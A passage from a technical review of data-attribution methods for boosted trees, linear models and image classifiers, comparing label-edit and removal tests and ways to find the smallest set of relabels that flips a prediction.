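BoostIn gives the earliest trees about twice the weight of the latest, while LeafInfSP gives the latest trees five times the weight of the earliest. Late trees mostly correct small leftover errors, so sharing a leaf in a late tree is weaker evidence that two records are relevant to each other. LeafInfluence also uses the slope of the loss at the end of training, but it accounts for how later trees respond to a change in an earlier one.

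SubSample likely did poorly because its scores are noisy and probably unconverted. A version trained on data with randomly edited labels might do much better. It would compare models trained with a record's original label to models trained with the target label.

### The larger data sets

Brophy divided the data sets by how much computing they required, which depends on more than the number of rows. Credit, with 30,000 rows, is among the 13 smaller data sets, but Vaccine, with 26,707, is not. LeafRefit's running time grows with the square of the number of training examples and with the number of trees, so LeafRefit would take longer on Vaccine than on Credit if Vaccine's model had about 26 per cent more trees.

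LeafRefit and LeafInfluence have no results on the other nine data sets, so how well they would rank labels on large data is unknown. LeafRefit might still come first if someone ran the computation.

The recommendation of TREX or TreeSim for larger data has a further weakness. The results behind it pool all 22 data sets and do not show the nine larger ones separately, so the smaller data sets supply 59 per cent of the average. A method can lead such an average while doing badly on large data:

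| Method | Average rank on 13 smaller sets | Average rank on 9 larger sets | Average over all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a pooled average could favour method A even if method B were clearly better on the larger sets. Reporting results separately for each of the nine data sets would fix this, although nine are enough to detect only fairly consistent differences. In a two-sided sign test at the 5 per cent level, one method would have to beat another on at least eight of them.

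TREX and TreeSim are still sensible choices for large data, since they do well on the 13 smaller sets and run quickly. There is less reason to prefer them to BoostIn, which is about as fast and has a loss increase similar to TreeSim's on the smaller sets. Anyone with a large data set can find out which method works best on it by retraining on each method's list, which takes a fraction of a second per list on data the size of Credit.

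### Why LOO chooses poor groups

LOO gives the exact effect of a single change but is poor at choosing groups of examples. When Brophy and colleagues removed its top-ranked examples one at a time, the loss jumped after the first removal and fell back, on average, after the second.

This happens because removing a single example can change the trees. A GBDT program chooses the split with the highest gain, a measure of how much the split reduces the training loss. If two splits have almost equal gains, removing one example can change which one the program chooses, and this may send the test instance to a different leaf. LOO gives that example a high score, but the score reflects one particular change in the trees.

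Suppose a tree has three candidate splits, A, B and C. Removing record 1 raises the gain of B by 0.2. Removing record 2 raises the gain of C by 0.2 and lowers the gain of B by 0.2.

| Records removed | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Chosen split | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | A | 0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 | B | 0.30 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 10.1 | C | 0.10 |
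| 1 and 2 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 10.1 | C | 0.10 |

LOO ranks record 1 first and record 2 second, and both scores are correct. Added together, the scores predict a 0.40 rise in loss, but removing both records raises it by only 0.10, a third of the effect of removing record 1 alone. In a real model, a changed split also alters the errors that later trees have to correct, so one removal can cause a series of further changes.

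An example's leave-one-out (LOO) score is the sum of a gradual part, from shifting leaf values, and a jump, from changed splits. LeafRefit ignores the jumps, so it is unreliable for single examples whose removal changes the trees, as Sharchilev and colleagues showed on the Adult census data. For a group of examples, ignoring the jumps can help. The gradual parts of many examples tend to add up, but the jumps mostly do not, because each one depends on the rest of the data staying the same.

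Suppose the gradual parts and the jumps are independent and normally distributed across examples, and the jumps have three times the standard deviation of the gradual parts. LOO ranks examples by the sum of the two, so the examples it selects have gradual parts that are, on average, only $1/\sqrt{1+3^2} = 0.32$ times as large as those chosen by ranking on the gradual part alone. If only the gradual parts accumulate, LOO's list achieves about a third of the possible effect.

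The one-at-a-time experiment covered removals, but label edits probably cause the same problem, because relabelling a well-fitted record disturbs the sums behind a split far more than deleting it does (see the section on edit scores). For models trained with squared error, testers could measure the problem directly. With fixed trees, the effects of label edits on a prediction add up exactly, so if the effects measured by LOO don't add up, the splits must have changed.

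### Greedy selection can fail without any trees

Greedily choosing the examples with the highest individual scores can fail even when every score is exact and the model has no splits to change. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved this for removals in linear regression and identified two causes, which they call amplification and cancellation.

Amplification means that removing a group has a larger effect than the sum of its members' individual effects. It is strongest for near copies with high leverage. The leverage $h$ of a training example measures how strongly its own label determines the model's prediction for it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a data set contains several identical records, the effect of removing $c$ of them, relative to removing one, is

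$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h}$$

The table applies this formula to ten identical records, each with a leverage of 0.09, and compares the result with the effect of relabeling them.

| Records changed | Effect of removal, relative to one removal | Effect of relabelling, relative to one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 10 | 91 | 10 |

If a training set contains ten copies of a record, removing one makes little difference because nine remain. A greedy ranking therefore places these copies low and may never reach them. But removing all ten would leave no data to constrain the model's fit in that region, and could have a larger effect than removing any other ten records.

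Cancellation means that removing two examples has less effect than removing one of them. An example's effect depends on its residual, taken here as the model's prediction minus the label, and removing another example changes that residual. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the residuals of two examples, $h_{22}$ the leverage of example 2, and $h_{12}$ the cross-leverage, which measures how strongly the label of one affects the prediction for the other. After the removal of example 2, the residual of example 1 becomes

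$$r_1 + \frac{h_{12}\,r_2}{1-h_{22}}$$

With $r_1 = 0.2$, $r_2 = -1$, $h_{12} = 0.3$ and $h_{22} = 0.25$, removing example 2 changes the residual of example 1 from 0.2 to −0.2. Removing example 1 then moves the fit in the opposite direction from before, and can undo part of the effect of removing example 2.

Neither problem affects label edits in linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. Relabelling a record does not change the weights, although deleting it does.

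Label edits in logistic regression fall between these two cases. Training finds the parameters $\theta$ at which

$$\sum_i p_i(\theta)\,x_i = \sum_i y_i\,x_i$$

where $p_i(\theta)$ is the predicted probability for example $i$. Label edits add up exactly on the right-hand side, but the parameters respond to the total along a curve. The edits therefore interact only through this curvature, whereas a removal also deletes a term from the left-hand side.

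Hu and colleagues' results help explain why it is hard to choose which group of training examples to remove, but for label edits in boosted trees, the main difficulty is probably that the edits change the trees' splits.

### How far greedy choices are from the best set

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a way to compute the best set of removals exactly for one class of problems. The simplest is a regression with a single slope $\hat\beta$, after adjusting for other variables. If $\tilde x_i$ is example $i$'s adjusted feature and $\tilde r_i$ its adjusted label minus the fitted value, removing a set $S$ lowers the slope by

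$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{-S} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \tilde x_i\,\tilde r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} \tilde x_i^2}$$

The numerator is a sum of individual scores, but the examples interact through the denominator, which shrinks as the set grows. Trying every set of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Konrad and Kuschnig avoid this search by repeatedly improving a guess $\eta$ for the best achievable ratio. They give each example the score $\tilde x_i \tilde r_i + \eta\,\tilde x_i^2$, take the $k$ examples with the highest scores, and use this set's ratio as the next guess. They stop when the set no longer changes, and they prove that the result is the best set. On a million examples, the method took a median of three rounds, and selecting 100,000 of them took less than 0.2 seconds.

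Konrad and Kuschnig compared their exact method with a greedy search that rescores the remaining examples after each removal, using data from seven randomised trials of microcredit. Removing one observation was enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change in the estimate but often chose different observations. When changing the estimate in one direction in the Mongolian trial, it made a poor choice early and fell well short of the largest possible change because it could not drop an observation once selected.

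A label-edit test measures how much the loss changes, so it can't detect the more common of these two failures. Two methods can pick different records, and editing the labels of either set can raise the loss by the same amount. BoostIn and TreeSim could therefore tie and still give an analyst different sets of 20 credit records. Reporting how much the lists overlap, along with the change in loss, would show whether the methods pick the same records.

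The best sets of removals are also often not nested. For example, the best set of 21 may not contain the best set of 20, so a test that works down a single list cannot find the best set at every size. Editing labels leaves the features unchanged, so the denominator in Konrad and Kuschnig's formula stays the same. The best set of 21 edits for the slope is then the best set of 20 plus one more, and a single list is enough.

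These failures can occur in ordinary data. Earlier research found that approximations for dropping data can fail in adversarial examples or after removing more than 1 per cent of the data. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) instead looks for failures in natural data after removing a very small share. Brophy's budgets of 0.1 to 2 per cent cover both ranges.

One remedy is to include interactions in the score. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair of examples in a group to the usual sum of influence scores. For two examples $a$ and $b$ in logistic regression, the term is proportional to

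$$\kappa(a,b) = (p_a - y_a)\,(p_b - y_b)\,\langle x_a, x_b\rangle_M$$

where $\langle x_a, x_b \rangle_M$ measures the similarity of their features as it bears on the test loss. Across six combinations of data set and model, including small neural networks and an image classifier called ResNet-9, the extended score predicted the effect of removing groups much better than the plain sum did.

The same derivation works for label edits if we replace each error $p - y$ with $y^* - y$. If two training labels each have a predicted probability of 0.98, their edit scores are 50 times as large as their removal scores, and the interaction term for the pair is 2,500 times as large. Ignoring interactions should therefore distort the predicted size of a group's effect more for edits than for removals.

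It should not change which labels to edit in the usual test on a two-class logistic regression, though. Let $m$ be the estimated shift in the test instance's log-odds from all the edits together. Heo and colleagues' estimate of the change in loss then reduces to

$$g_e\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_e(1-p_e)\,m^2$$

where $g_e$ is the slope of the test loss and $p_e$ the predicted probability. When the edits raise the loss, this grows with the size of $m$, and $m$ is a plain sum over the edits. The examples with the largest individual scores still come first. With several classes, or when the target is the average loss over many test instances, the extra term can change the choice.

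### Rescoring after each change

In Brophy's experiment, recalculating the scores after each removal helped every method except random choice. Hu and colleagues studied this procedure, which they call the adaptive greedy method. It handles cancellation because the scores for the next removal come from a model trained without the examples already removed. Hu and colleagues prove that it finds the best pair of removals in their cancellation setting if that pair includes the most influential single example.

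In experiments, rescoring the training examples after each removal beat a fixed ranking at every set size, both in the average effect and in the share of test instances on which it did better. Up to 100 examples were removed from the training data for a linear regression on concrete strength and a logistic regression on simulated waveforms, and up to 50 for a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. The neural network results were averaged over five training runs to reduce the effect of chance.

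Rescoring does not solve amplification. If the best set is a cluster of similar records and the most influential single record lies outside it, the adaptive method mistakenly picks that record first and keeps it. Konrad and Kuschnig's Mongolian example shows the same kind of lasting error in real data.

All of this evidence concerns removal, so the benefit of rescoring for label edits is an inference. For boosted trees trained with squared error, rescoring does not help if the splits stay the same, because the AXIL weights do not depend on the labels. It can help only when retraining has changed the splits or, under logistic loss, when earlier edits have changed the curvature. It is most likely to help LOO, whose scores depend on the exact state of the trees.

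Retraining and rescoring after every edit adds a modest amount of computation for the fast methods. On Credit, retraining takes about 0.14 seconds and scoring with BoostIn 0.21 seconds, so 20 edits would take about 7 seconds per test instance, compared with about 18 hours for LOO. With BoostIn, the full 2 per cent budget of 480 edits would take just under three minutes. Rescoring after every 5 or 10 per cent of the budget would capture some of the benefit with far fewer rounds.

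### Newer methods for boosted trees

Research on the main recent methods for boosted trees has not produced a new ranking on label-edit tests. Choubey compared BoostInLCA only with BoostIn, so we can't tell from those results how it would compare with LeafRefit, TREX or TreeSim.

Besides changing labels with the trees fixed, Geertsema and Lu tested AXIL by retraining the model after removing examples rather than relabelling them. On each of 20 regression data sets, they ranked the training examples by the absolute value of their scores, removed increasing shares of them, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the total change in the prediction. Compared with BoostIn, TREX and LeafInfluence, AXIL did best on 14 data sets, tied statistically for best on four, and lost narrowly on two.

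Changing labels and then retraining would combine the two tests, and there is good reason to expect AXIL to do well. For a model trained with squared error, LeafRefit's edit calculation changes one label and refits every leaf value with the splits fixed. AXIL's $\Delta_i = k_{e,i}\,(y^* - y_i)$ is the same change in the prediction, as long as both calculations treat the starting average and any leaf penalty in the same way. The change in half the squared error follows directly:

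$$(\hat y_e - y_e)\,\Delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta_i^2$$

AXIL can therefore reproduce LeafRefit's edit scores for regression in time proportional to $Tn$ instead of $Tn^2$. With 100,000 training examples, that is roughly 100,000 times fewer steps. LeafRefit, which ranks first on small data, would then be practical on large regression data sets too. Retraining could still change the splits, so this needs testing. The exact equivalence does not hold for classifiers trained with logistic loss.

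### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the type of model, the number of training records, and whether the analyst wants to change one label or many.

| Task | Method to try first | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Find the single most influential label | LOO, with the label changed | One retraining per training record |
| Edit many labels in a classifier with up to a few thousand records | LeafRefit | Assumes fixed splits |
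| Edit many labels in a squared-error model of any size | AXIL weights times the change in label | No published label-edit test with retraining |
| Edit many labels in a larger classifier | TreeSim or TREX, with BoostIn as a check | Evidence on large data is not reported separately |

LeafRefit's running time limits the size of the data sets it can handle. It took almost ten hours on Credit, which has 24,000 training examples. With the same number of trees, it would take about 40 seconds on the 800 training records in the German credit data and about 26 minutes on 5,000 records. The case for using it is strongest with XGBoost and CatBoost, where its lead was clearest.

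TreeSim is the simplest of the fast methods. Analysts who use TREX should check that its surrogate reproduces the GBDT's predictions before trusting its ranking. For a classifier with smooth parameters, such as logistic regression, the influence-function edit score is a better starting point than any of the tree methods.

An analyst who wants to explain one prediction can try several methods. Scoring the Credit data with TreeSim, BoostIn and TREX takes just over a second altogether, and retraining after editing the records on each list, at five budgets, takes about two more. The analyst can then keep the list that changes the prediction most and compare its effect with that of random edits to records of the same class. If two lists have similar effects but share few records, both are worth examining.

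## Comparing label edits with removing the same examples

Removing a group of training examples takes away whatever support they gave to a prediction. Relabelling them does this too, but it also adds evidence for a different answer, so it can have a very different effect on the prediction.

### Necessity and contrary evidence

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) explain the difference for image classifiers in *Datamodels*. If removing a small set of training images makes a network misclassify a test image, the network needed those images to classify it correctly. Relabelling images can cause the same mistake even when the network needs no such set, because consistently wrong labels are a much stronger signal than missing images.

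Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant who resembles 500 past bad risks. If the analysts delete the 20 most similar records, the other 480 still support the rejection, and the applicant's rating hardly changes. If they relabel those 20 as good risks instead, a flexible model may learn to approve anyone who closely resembles them, including this applicant. Both results are correct, because the rejection doesn't depend on those 20 records even though changing their labels could overturn it.

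Removing an example sometimes has no effect. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) describes a curve that passes exactly through a training point close to the test instance. Deleting the point doesn't change the curve, because the point had no error and its neighbours are enough to keep the fit the same. Its removal score is therefore zero, although changing its label would bend the curve near the test instance.

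Yang and colleagues also prove that, for squared error and cross-entropy, an influence function's removal score equals the estimated effect of changing the example's label to the model's prediction. In this sense, removal is a small label edit. If an example has label 1 and a predicted probability of 0.98, removing it is like changing the label to 0.98, while a full edit changes it to 0.

In a simple majority vote, flipping a prediction takes about twice as many removals as edits, because each edit takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 60 examples vote for a class and 20 vote against it, reversing the result takes 41 removals or 21 edits.

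A ratio above two has two likely explanations. Each edit may be more than twice as strong as a removal because the model already fits the example well, as the algebra of edit scores implies. Or examples further down the list may have less influence. For example, suppose each edit is exactly twice as strong as a removal, and the total influence of the top $k$ examples grows with $\sqrt{k}$. To match the edits, the removed examples need twice as much total influence, which takes four times as many examples.

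### Boosted trees

Brophy and colleagues ran both tests on the same data sets, with the same budgets and number of test instances. The table compares the results on the 13 smaller data sets.

| Method | Removal | Label edits |
|---|---|---|
| LeafRefit | Ranks first | Ranks first |
| LeafInfluence | Close behind, level with BoostIn | Ranks highly |
| BoostIn | Close behind, with a slightly larger average rise in loss than any other method | Ranks below LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
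| TREX and TreeSim | Slightly behind the leaders | Rank highly |
| SubSample | Does well, but less so once larger data sets are included | Ranks below BoostIn |
| LOO | Barely better than random | Poor |

LeafRefit stays in first place when labels are edited instead of examples removed. The main change is that TREX and TreeSim overtake BoostIn. This fits the algebra of edit scores, in which BoostIn mainly measures shared leaves, as TreeSim does. BoostIn therefore loses any advantage it gains under removal by accounting for each example's error.

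The change in ranking probably involves fairly small differences. When Brophy and colleagues correlate all the methods, the removal scores of BoostIn, LeafInfSP, TreeSim and TREX form a cluster. BoostIn's rise in loss under label edits is also close to TreeSim's.

Most methods use converted scores for label edits, so testers usually relabel different examples from the ones they remove. If a method's ranking changes between the two tests, the cause could be the different examples, the switch from removing to relabeling, or both.

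Two other experiments in the same study used the same ranked lists, one to remove examples and the other to relabel them. Brophy and colleagues summed each training example's removal scores over 10 per cent of the test examples and ranked the training examples by the total. They removed the top-ranked examples in steps of 5 per cent, up to half the training data, and measured the loss on the remaining test examples. Then, starting again from the original data, they gave the examples on those lists random new labels, or the opposite label if there were only two classes.

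Each method used the same list of examples for removal and relabelling, but the methods ranked differently in the two tests. Under removal, BoostIn and LeafInfSP were well ahead of the other methods, raising the loss 2.2 and 1.7 times as much as random choice. Under relabelling, BoostIn was clearly first by loss, but LeafInfSP did less well than it had under removal. BoostIn and TreeSim did best by accuracy after relabelling.

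The algebra suggests that this is because LeafInfSP gives more weight than BoostIn to late trees, where only badly fitted examples still have large errors. Those errors matter when the examples are removed, but they don't make the examples especially important when the labels are changed. The evidence is indirect, though, because these experiments measure the loss on a whole test set and change far more of the data than a test on one prediction does.

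### Datamodels and image classifiers

A datamodel is a linear formula that predicts a network's output for one test image from the set $S'$ of training images used to train it:

$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is the attribution score of training image $i$. The output is the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then fitted the formula to the margins, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

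They used these weights to estimate the removal support of 300 test images, meaning the smallest set of training images whose removal causes a misclassification. For each test image, they removed the training images with the highest weights in sets that doubled in size from 10 to 1,280, trained 20 networks on each reduced training set, and estimated how many removals brought the average margin to zero. These estimates were often too small. When they removed the estimated sets and retrained, only 67 per cent of the test images were misclassified on average, so they enlarged every set by 20 per cent, which raised the figure to 92 per cent.

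About half of the test images had an estimated removal support of 250 training images or fewer. (The paper's introduction gives a figure below 200.) For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to flip the prediction. The other attribution methods tested found much larger sets, and even the best of them needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the predictions.

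Ilyas and colleagues used the same test images and the same ranking for the mislabelling test. For each test image, they took the top 2, 4 and so on up to 256 training images and relabelled them as the wrong class that networks trained on the full data scored highest for that test image. Relabelling 35 training images was enough to flip half of the predictions, while removal took about six or seven times as many.

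Both tests use the same ranking, so this gap comes from the difference between relabelling images and removing them. If anything, the gap understates what relabelling can do, because datamodel weights measure the effect of an image's presence. With a ranking designed for label edits, fewer than 35 edits might be enough. All these numbers are upper limits, because a better search could find a smaller set.

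The ratio is well above the two-to-one that a simple vote would give, but the published figures do not show why. It would help to measure how far the margin moves when the same 20 images are removed and when they are relabelled instead. If relabelling moved the margin about twice as far as removal, the rest of the gap would come from weaker examples further down the list. If it moved the margin five or six times as far, the gap would come from the stronger effect of each label edit.

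### Similarity against attribution on the same images

In *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) ran both tests on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Their method used features from a self-supervised network, which learned from the images without their labels, and nothing from the classifier under study. For each test image, they trained a linear classifier to separate it from all the training images of the same class. The training images closest to the test image's side of the boundary ranked first.

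They compared this similarity ranking with datamodels and with TRAK, a method that approximates a network with a simpler model built from its gradients and averages scores over several trained networks. The mislabelling test used the class with the second-highest score as the new label. The table also gives each method's linear datamodeling score, the correlation measure based on random training subsets.

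| Method | Networks trained to produce the scores | Predictions flipped by mislabelling fewer than 30 images | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 300,000 | 50% | 0.56 |
| Similarity | 1 | 47% | 0.08 |
| TRAK | 100 | 20% | 0.22 |

Similarity and datamodels are practically tied in the mislabelling test. The gap is three test images out of 100, and Singla and colleagues' search finds set sizes only to within about ten images. For 32 of the test images, similarity found a smaller set to mislabel than the full datamodels did.

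When images are removed, the full datamodels clearly outperform the similarity ranking. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that removing 250 images chosen by the full datamodels was enough to flip the predictions for half of their test images, whereas removing fewer than 500 chosen by similarity flipped 23 per cent. The two studies used different samples of test images but similar networks and training settings. Datamodels fitted to only 10,000 networks also flipped 23 per cent with fewer than 500 removals. With up to 1,280 removals, the similarity ranking flipped 55 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for those datamodels and 28 per cent for TRAK with 20 networks.

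The linear datamodeling score is a misleading guide to which method to use for label edits. TRAK scores almost three times as high as similarity, but it flips fewer than half as many predictions. Part of the reason is that the score uses all attribution values, including negative ones, while a targeted test uses only the highest-ranked examples. Singla and colleagues had to adapt their method to calculate the score, because it normally ranks only the images that support the prediction.

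### Loans and text

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* makes a similar comparison for logistic regression. Its search adds up estimated effects until they are large enough to flip the prediction. The table shows how many training examples, on average, the paper's relabelling method and the better of two removal methods select on clean data.

| Data set | Labels changed | Examples removed | Ratio |
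|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 67 | 440 | 6.6 |
| Film reviews | 139 | 637 | 4.6 |
| Hate speech | 49 | 412 | 8.3 |

The ratios in the table are close to the one for images, but less reliable because the set sizes come from estimated effects rather than from retraining. In the earlier ten-label example, the influence formula gave a ratio of ten removals per edit when the true ratio was about two. A similar error may inflate the ratios here.

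The removal counts also depend heavily on the search algorithm. An older algorithm selected 965 loan records, 713 reviews and 769 hate-speech posts for removal. The better algorithm roughly halved the counts for loans and hate speech, and a further improvement might reduce them again.

The same paper repeats the comparison after flipping 30 per cent of the training labels, this time using only test examples that the resulting model misclassified. Adding together the mislabelled and correctly labelled examples in each set gives these averages:

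| Data set | Labels changed | Examples removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 34.5 | 72.6 | 2.1 |
| Film reviews | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Hate speech | 64.0 | 125.2 | 2.0 |

The gap shrinks to about two to one, as expected from the algebra of edit scores. With 30 per cent of the labels wrong, a well-calibrated model can give a typical correct label a probability of only about 0.7. Its error is then about 0.3 on a correctly labelled example and 0.7 on a mislabelled one. The average error over the removal sets is roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so removing an example should have a little over half the effect of relabelling it.

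Diminishing returns would also lead to a smaller gap here, because most of the sets are much smaller and their examples come from near the top of the list. For film reviews, the relabelling set falls from an average of 139 examples to about two. These test examples were probably close to the decision threshold, so the noise may not be the only cause of the drop.

### Whether similarity gains from label edits

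In the two studies that allow a comparison, similarity methods do better relative to other methods when labels are edited than when the same examples are removed. In boosted trees, TREX and TreeSim move up the rankings. On images, similarity goes from well behind the full datamodels to level with them. The text experiments compare several gradient-similarity measures on film reviews, but they can't show whether the same happens there because they only relabel the chosen examples and never remove them.

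The cancellation of an example's own error could explain much of the result on images. Deng and colleagues explain that TRAK multiplies each training image's score by one minus the probability the network gives its correct class. TRAK therefore tends to rank well-fitted images low, even if they closely resemble the test image and would have a large effect if relabelled.

Similarity rankings and datamodels don't have this factor. Datamodel weights come from the observed margins of many networks trained on random subsets. This fits the mislabelling test, where both methods flip more than twice as many predictions as TRAK. Singla and colleagues did not repeat the test with the factor removed from TRAK, which would check the explanation directly. If removing it raised the share of flipped predictions from 20 per cent to about 47, the factor would account for most of the gap.

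They also ranked images for removal by the cosine similarity of their gradients, which divides each gradient by its length and so discards most of the information about the size of the error. This method should do badly if the size of the error is essential for choosing removals, but for sets of fewer than 200 images it did better than their main similarity method. So ignoring the size of the error does not always hurt a method under removal, and the quality of the similarity measure matters too.

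### Ranking only examples of the same class

The strong results on images may instead arise because Singla and colleagues rank only training images of the test image's class, a restriction that may be especially useful for label edits. Suppose the test image shows a dog and the target label is "cat". Relabelling a dog as a cat weakens the evidence for "dog" and strengthens the evidence for "cat", whereas relabelling a truck as a cat only strengthens the evidence for "cat". An image already labelled "cat" uses up part of the budget without changing anything.

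Self-supervised features particularly need a same-class filter because they don't use labels, and a photograph of a cat may look very much like one of a dog. Singla and colleagues got better results when they restricted the ranking to one class, but they tested this only for removal. The benefit could be larger for label edits, because editing images from other classes can accomplish nothing.

The restriction cannot be the whole explanation, though. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 30 edits change 0.6 per cent of one class's labels. Thirty random edits within that class would be very unlikely to flip nearly half of the test predictions. The choice of features also affects the results under mislabelling, even though every version of the method uses the same restriction. Features from MoCo, which Singla and colleagues chose, did better than those from the other self-supervised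 methods they tried.

The restriction may still explain part of the lead over TRAK. Datamodels probably need it less, because the training images with the most positive weights tend to be similar images from the test image's class, as Ilyas and colleagues found. The simplest check would be to restrict TRAK's list in the same way and repeat the mislabelling test. A list of random images from the same class would show how much the restriction achieves on its own. Ilyas and colleagues report a baseline of this kind only for removal, as do Brophy and colleagues.

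The restriction explains less for boosted trees. When a two-class model classifies the test instance correctly, TreeSim and BoostIn's edit score both rank examples of that instance's class first, so TreeSim's gain on BoostIn must have another source, plausibly the cancellation of errors. Some of SubSample's fall, however, may come from edits that change nothing.

### Which test to run

Removal is the right test when the examples might have to be deleted, such as when a customer asks a bank to delete a record or a photographer withdraws permission to use a set of images. Removal also shows whether a decision depends on a few records. Label edits are more suitable when the labels are in doubt, such as when an applicant claims that the bank wrongly recorded similar borrowers as defaulters, or when an attacker may have tampered with the labels.

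Label edits also have a practical advantage when training involves randomness. The number of training runs needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If relabelling 20 examples moves a prediction five times as far as removing them, the tester needs a twenty-fifth as many runs for the same precision. The computation required limits these tests. Singla and colleagues trained 3,500 networks to test one ranking with one operation on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and they ran only the removal test on ImageNet, which is much larger.

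Relabelling is a strong intervention, but it can change a prediction for reasons that have little to do with why the model originally made it. Relabelling the 20 nearest neighbours of almost any test instance may create a new pattern for the model to learn. A method that only finds near neighbours will then do well, as the similarity ranking did without using the classifier. Removal adds no new pattern, so it is a stricter test of whether the model relied on the chosen examples.

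Running both tests on one list gives more information than either alone. If removing 20 records changes the applicant's rating substantially, the rating depends on those records. If removing them barely changes the rating but relabelling them changes it a lot, the records are relevant but many others support the same rating. If neither has much effect, the result is ambiguous, as with any small change in the loss.

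Common benchmarks for attribution methods do not include this pair of tests. The 2024 benchmark by Deng and colleagues uses the linear datamodeling score, agreement with leave-one-out retraining, and the detection of wrong labels. The first two measures are based on removal. In the detection task, testers corrupt some labels before training and check whether the method finds them, but they do not measure how editing labels changes a prediction. Of the three other libraries that Deng and colleagues review, OpenDataVal tests the removal and addition of examples, Influenciae tests only the detection of wrong labels, and pyDVL has no benchmark.

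More recent evaluations mostly follow the same pattern. In 2025, Yang and colleagues proposed an attribution method defined entirely by label changes. It replaces the training labels with versions that carry less information about the test instance, gradually moves them back to their true values, and adds up each example's effect as they change. But they evaluate it using only the linear datamodeling score and the detection of wrong labels. The 2026 work by Vary and colleagues on more efficient validation also relies on training with random subsets. Luo and colleagues are an exception, since their 2026 experiments on language models include both deletion and rewriting.

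A fuller comparison would rank the examples once by removal score and once by edit score, then apply both operations to both lists. Here is how the results might look, with invented numbers:

| Examples ranked by | Rise in loss after removal | Rise in loss after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Edit score | 0.04 | 0.45 |

In this case, relabelling has the larger effect whichever list the testers use, and each score works best for the operation it was designed to predict. Comparing only 0.06 with 0.45, as the usual pair of tests does, would mix the effect of the operation with the effect of the list. Testing all four combinations of list and operation for one attribution method on the Taiwanese credit data, with 100 test instances and five budgets, would take 2,000 retrainings, or a little under five minutes.

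## Finding the fewest label edits that flip the prediction

The label-edit test changes a set number of labels and measures how far the prediction moves. Analysts can also search for the fewest label changes that flip the prediction. A rejected applicant has little use for the change in loss after 20 edits, but may well want to know whether it would have taken 5 label changes in the bank's records or 500 to get an approval.

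### Why a search gives only an upper bound

The mislabel support of a test instance is the smallest set of training examples whose mislabelling makes the model misclassify that instance. Singla and colleagues define it for an average training run, since networks trained from different random seeds can give different predictions. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* looks for the smallest set whose relabelling changes the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was right, so it also covers cases such as an applicant whom a bank rejected by mistake.

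If relabeling 60 training records and retraining the model flips the prediction, the smallest set that can flip it has at most 60 records. A different set of 12 might also work, and proving that 60 is the minimum would require relabeling every smaller set and retraining each time. A failed attempt is even less informative, because a different 60 records might have worked. When a formula predicts that a set will work, the set's size is an upper bound only after retraining confirms the flip.

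The searches below all work down a single ranked list, so at best they find the shortest run of records from the top that flips the prediction. The smallest set that flips it may not be such a run, as Konrad and Kuschnig showed for removals. Several quite different sets may also flip the same prediction, as Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) note in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, an earlier paper on removals. Editing the labels of the records a search returns is therefore one way to reverse the prediction, but those records are not necessarily the reason the model made it.

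### Adding scores until the prediction crosses

The search in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* works as follows for a two-class model.

1. For every training example, estimate how much switching its label would change the test instance's predicted probability. This is an edit score from the influence formula for relabelling, applied to the probability instead of the loss.
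2. Sort the examples so that the edits that push hardest towards the other class come first.
3. Start from the original probability and add the scores in order until the total crosses the classification threshold, usually 0.5. The examples used so far form the set. If the total never crosses, report that there is no set.
4. Switch the labels in the set, retrain, and check whether the predicted class has changed.

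A small change to the ten-label logistic model from the section on edit scores shows how step 4 can fail. The model now has an unpenalised weight on one feature instead of a constant. The ten past applicants, nine good risks and one bad, all have a feature value of 1, so the fitted weight is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. Two new applicants have feature values of 0.2 and 2, so the model gives them probabilities of 0.61 and 0.99 of being good risks.

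As before, the influence formula estimates that switching one "good" label to "bad" lowers the weight by 1.11. Multiplying this change by each new applicant's feature value and by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that applicant's predicted probability, gives an edit score of −0.053 for the first applicant and −0.027 for the second.

| Labels switched | First applicant, estimated | First applicant, retrained | Second applicant, estimated | Second applicant, retrained |
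|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.608 | 0.988 | 0.988 |
| 1 | 0.555 | 0.569 | 0.961 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.542 | 0.934 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.520 | 0.907 | 0.692 |
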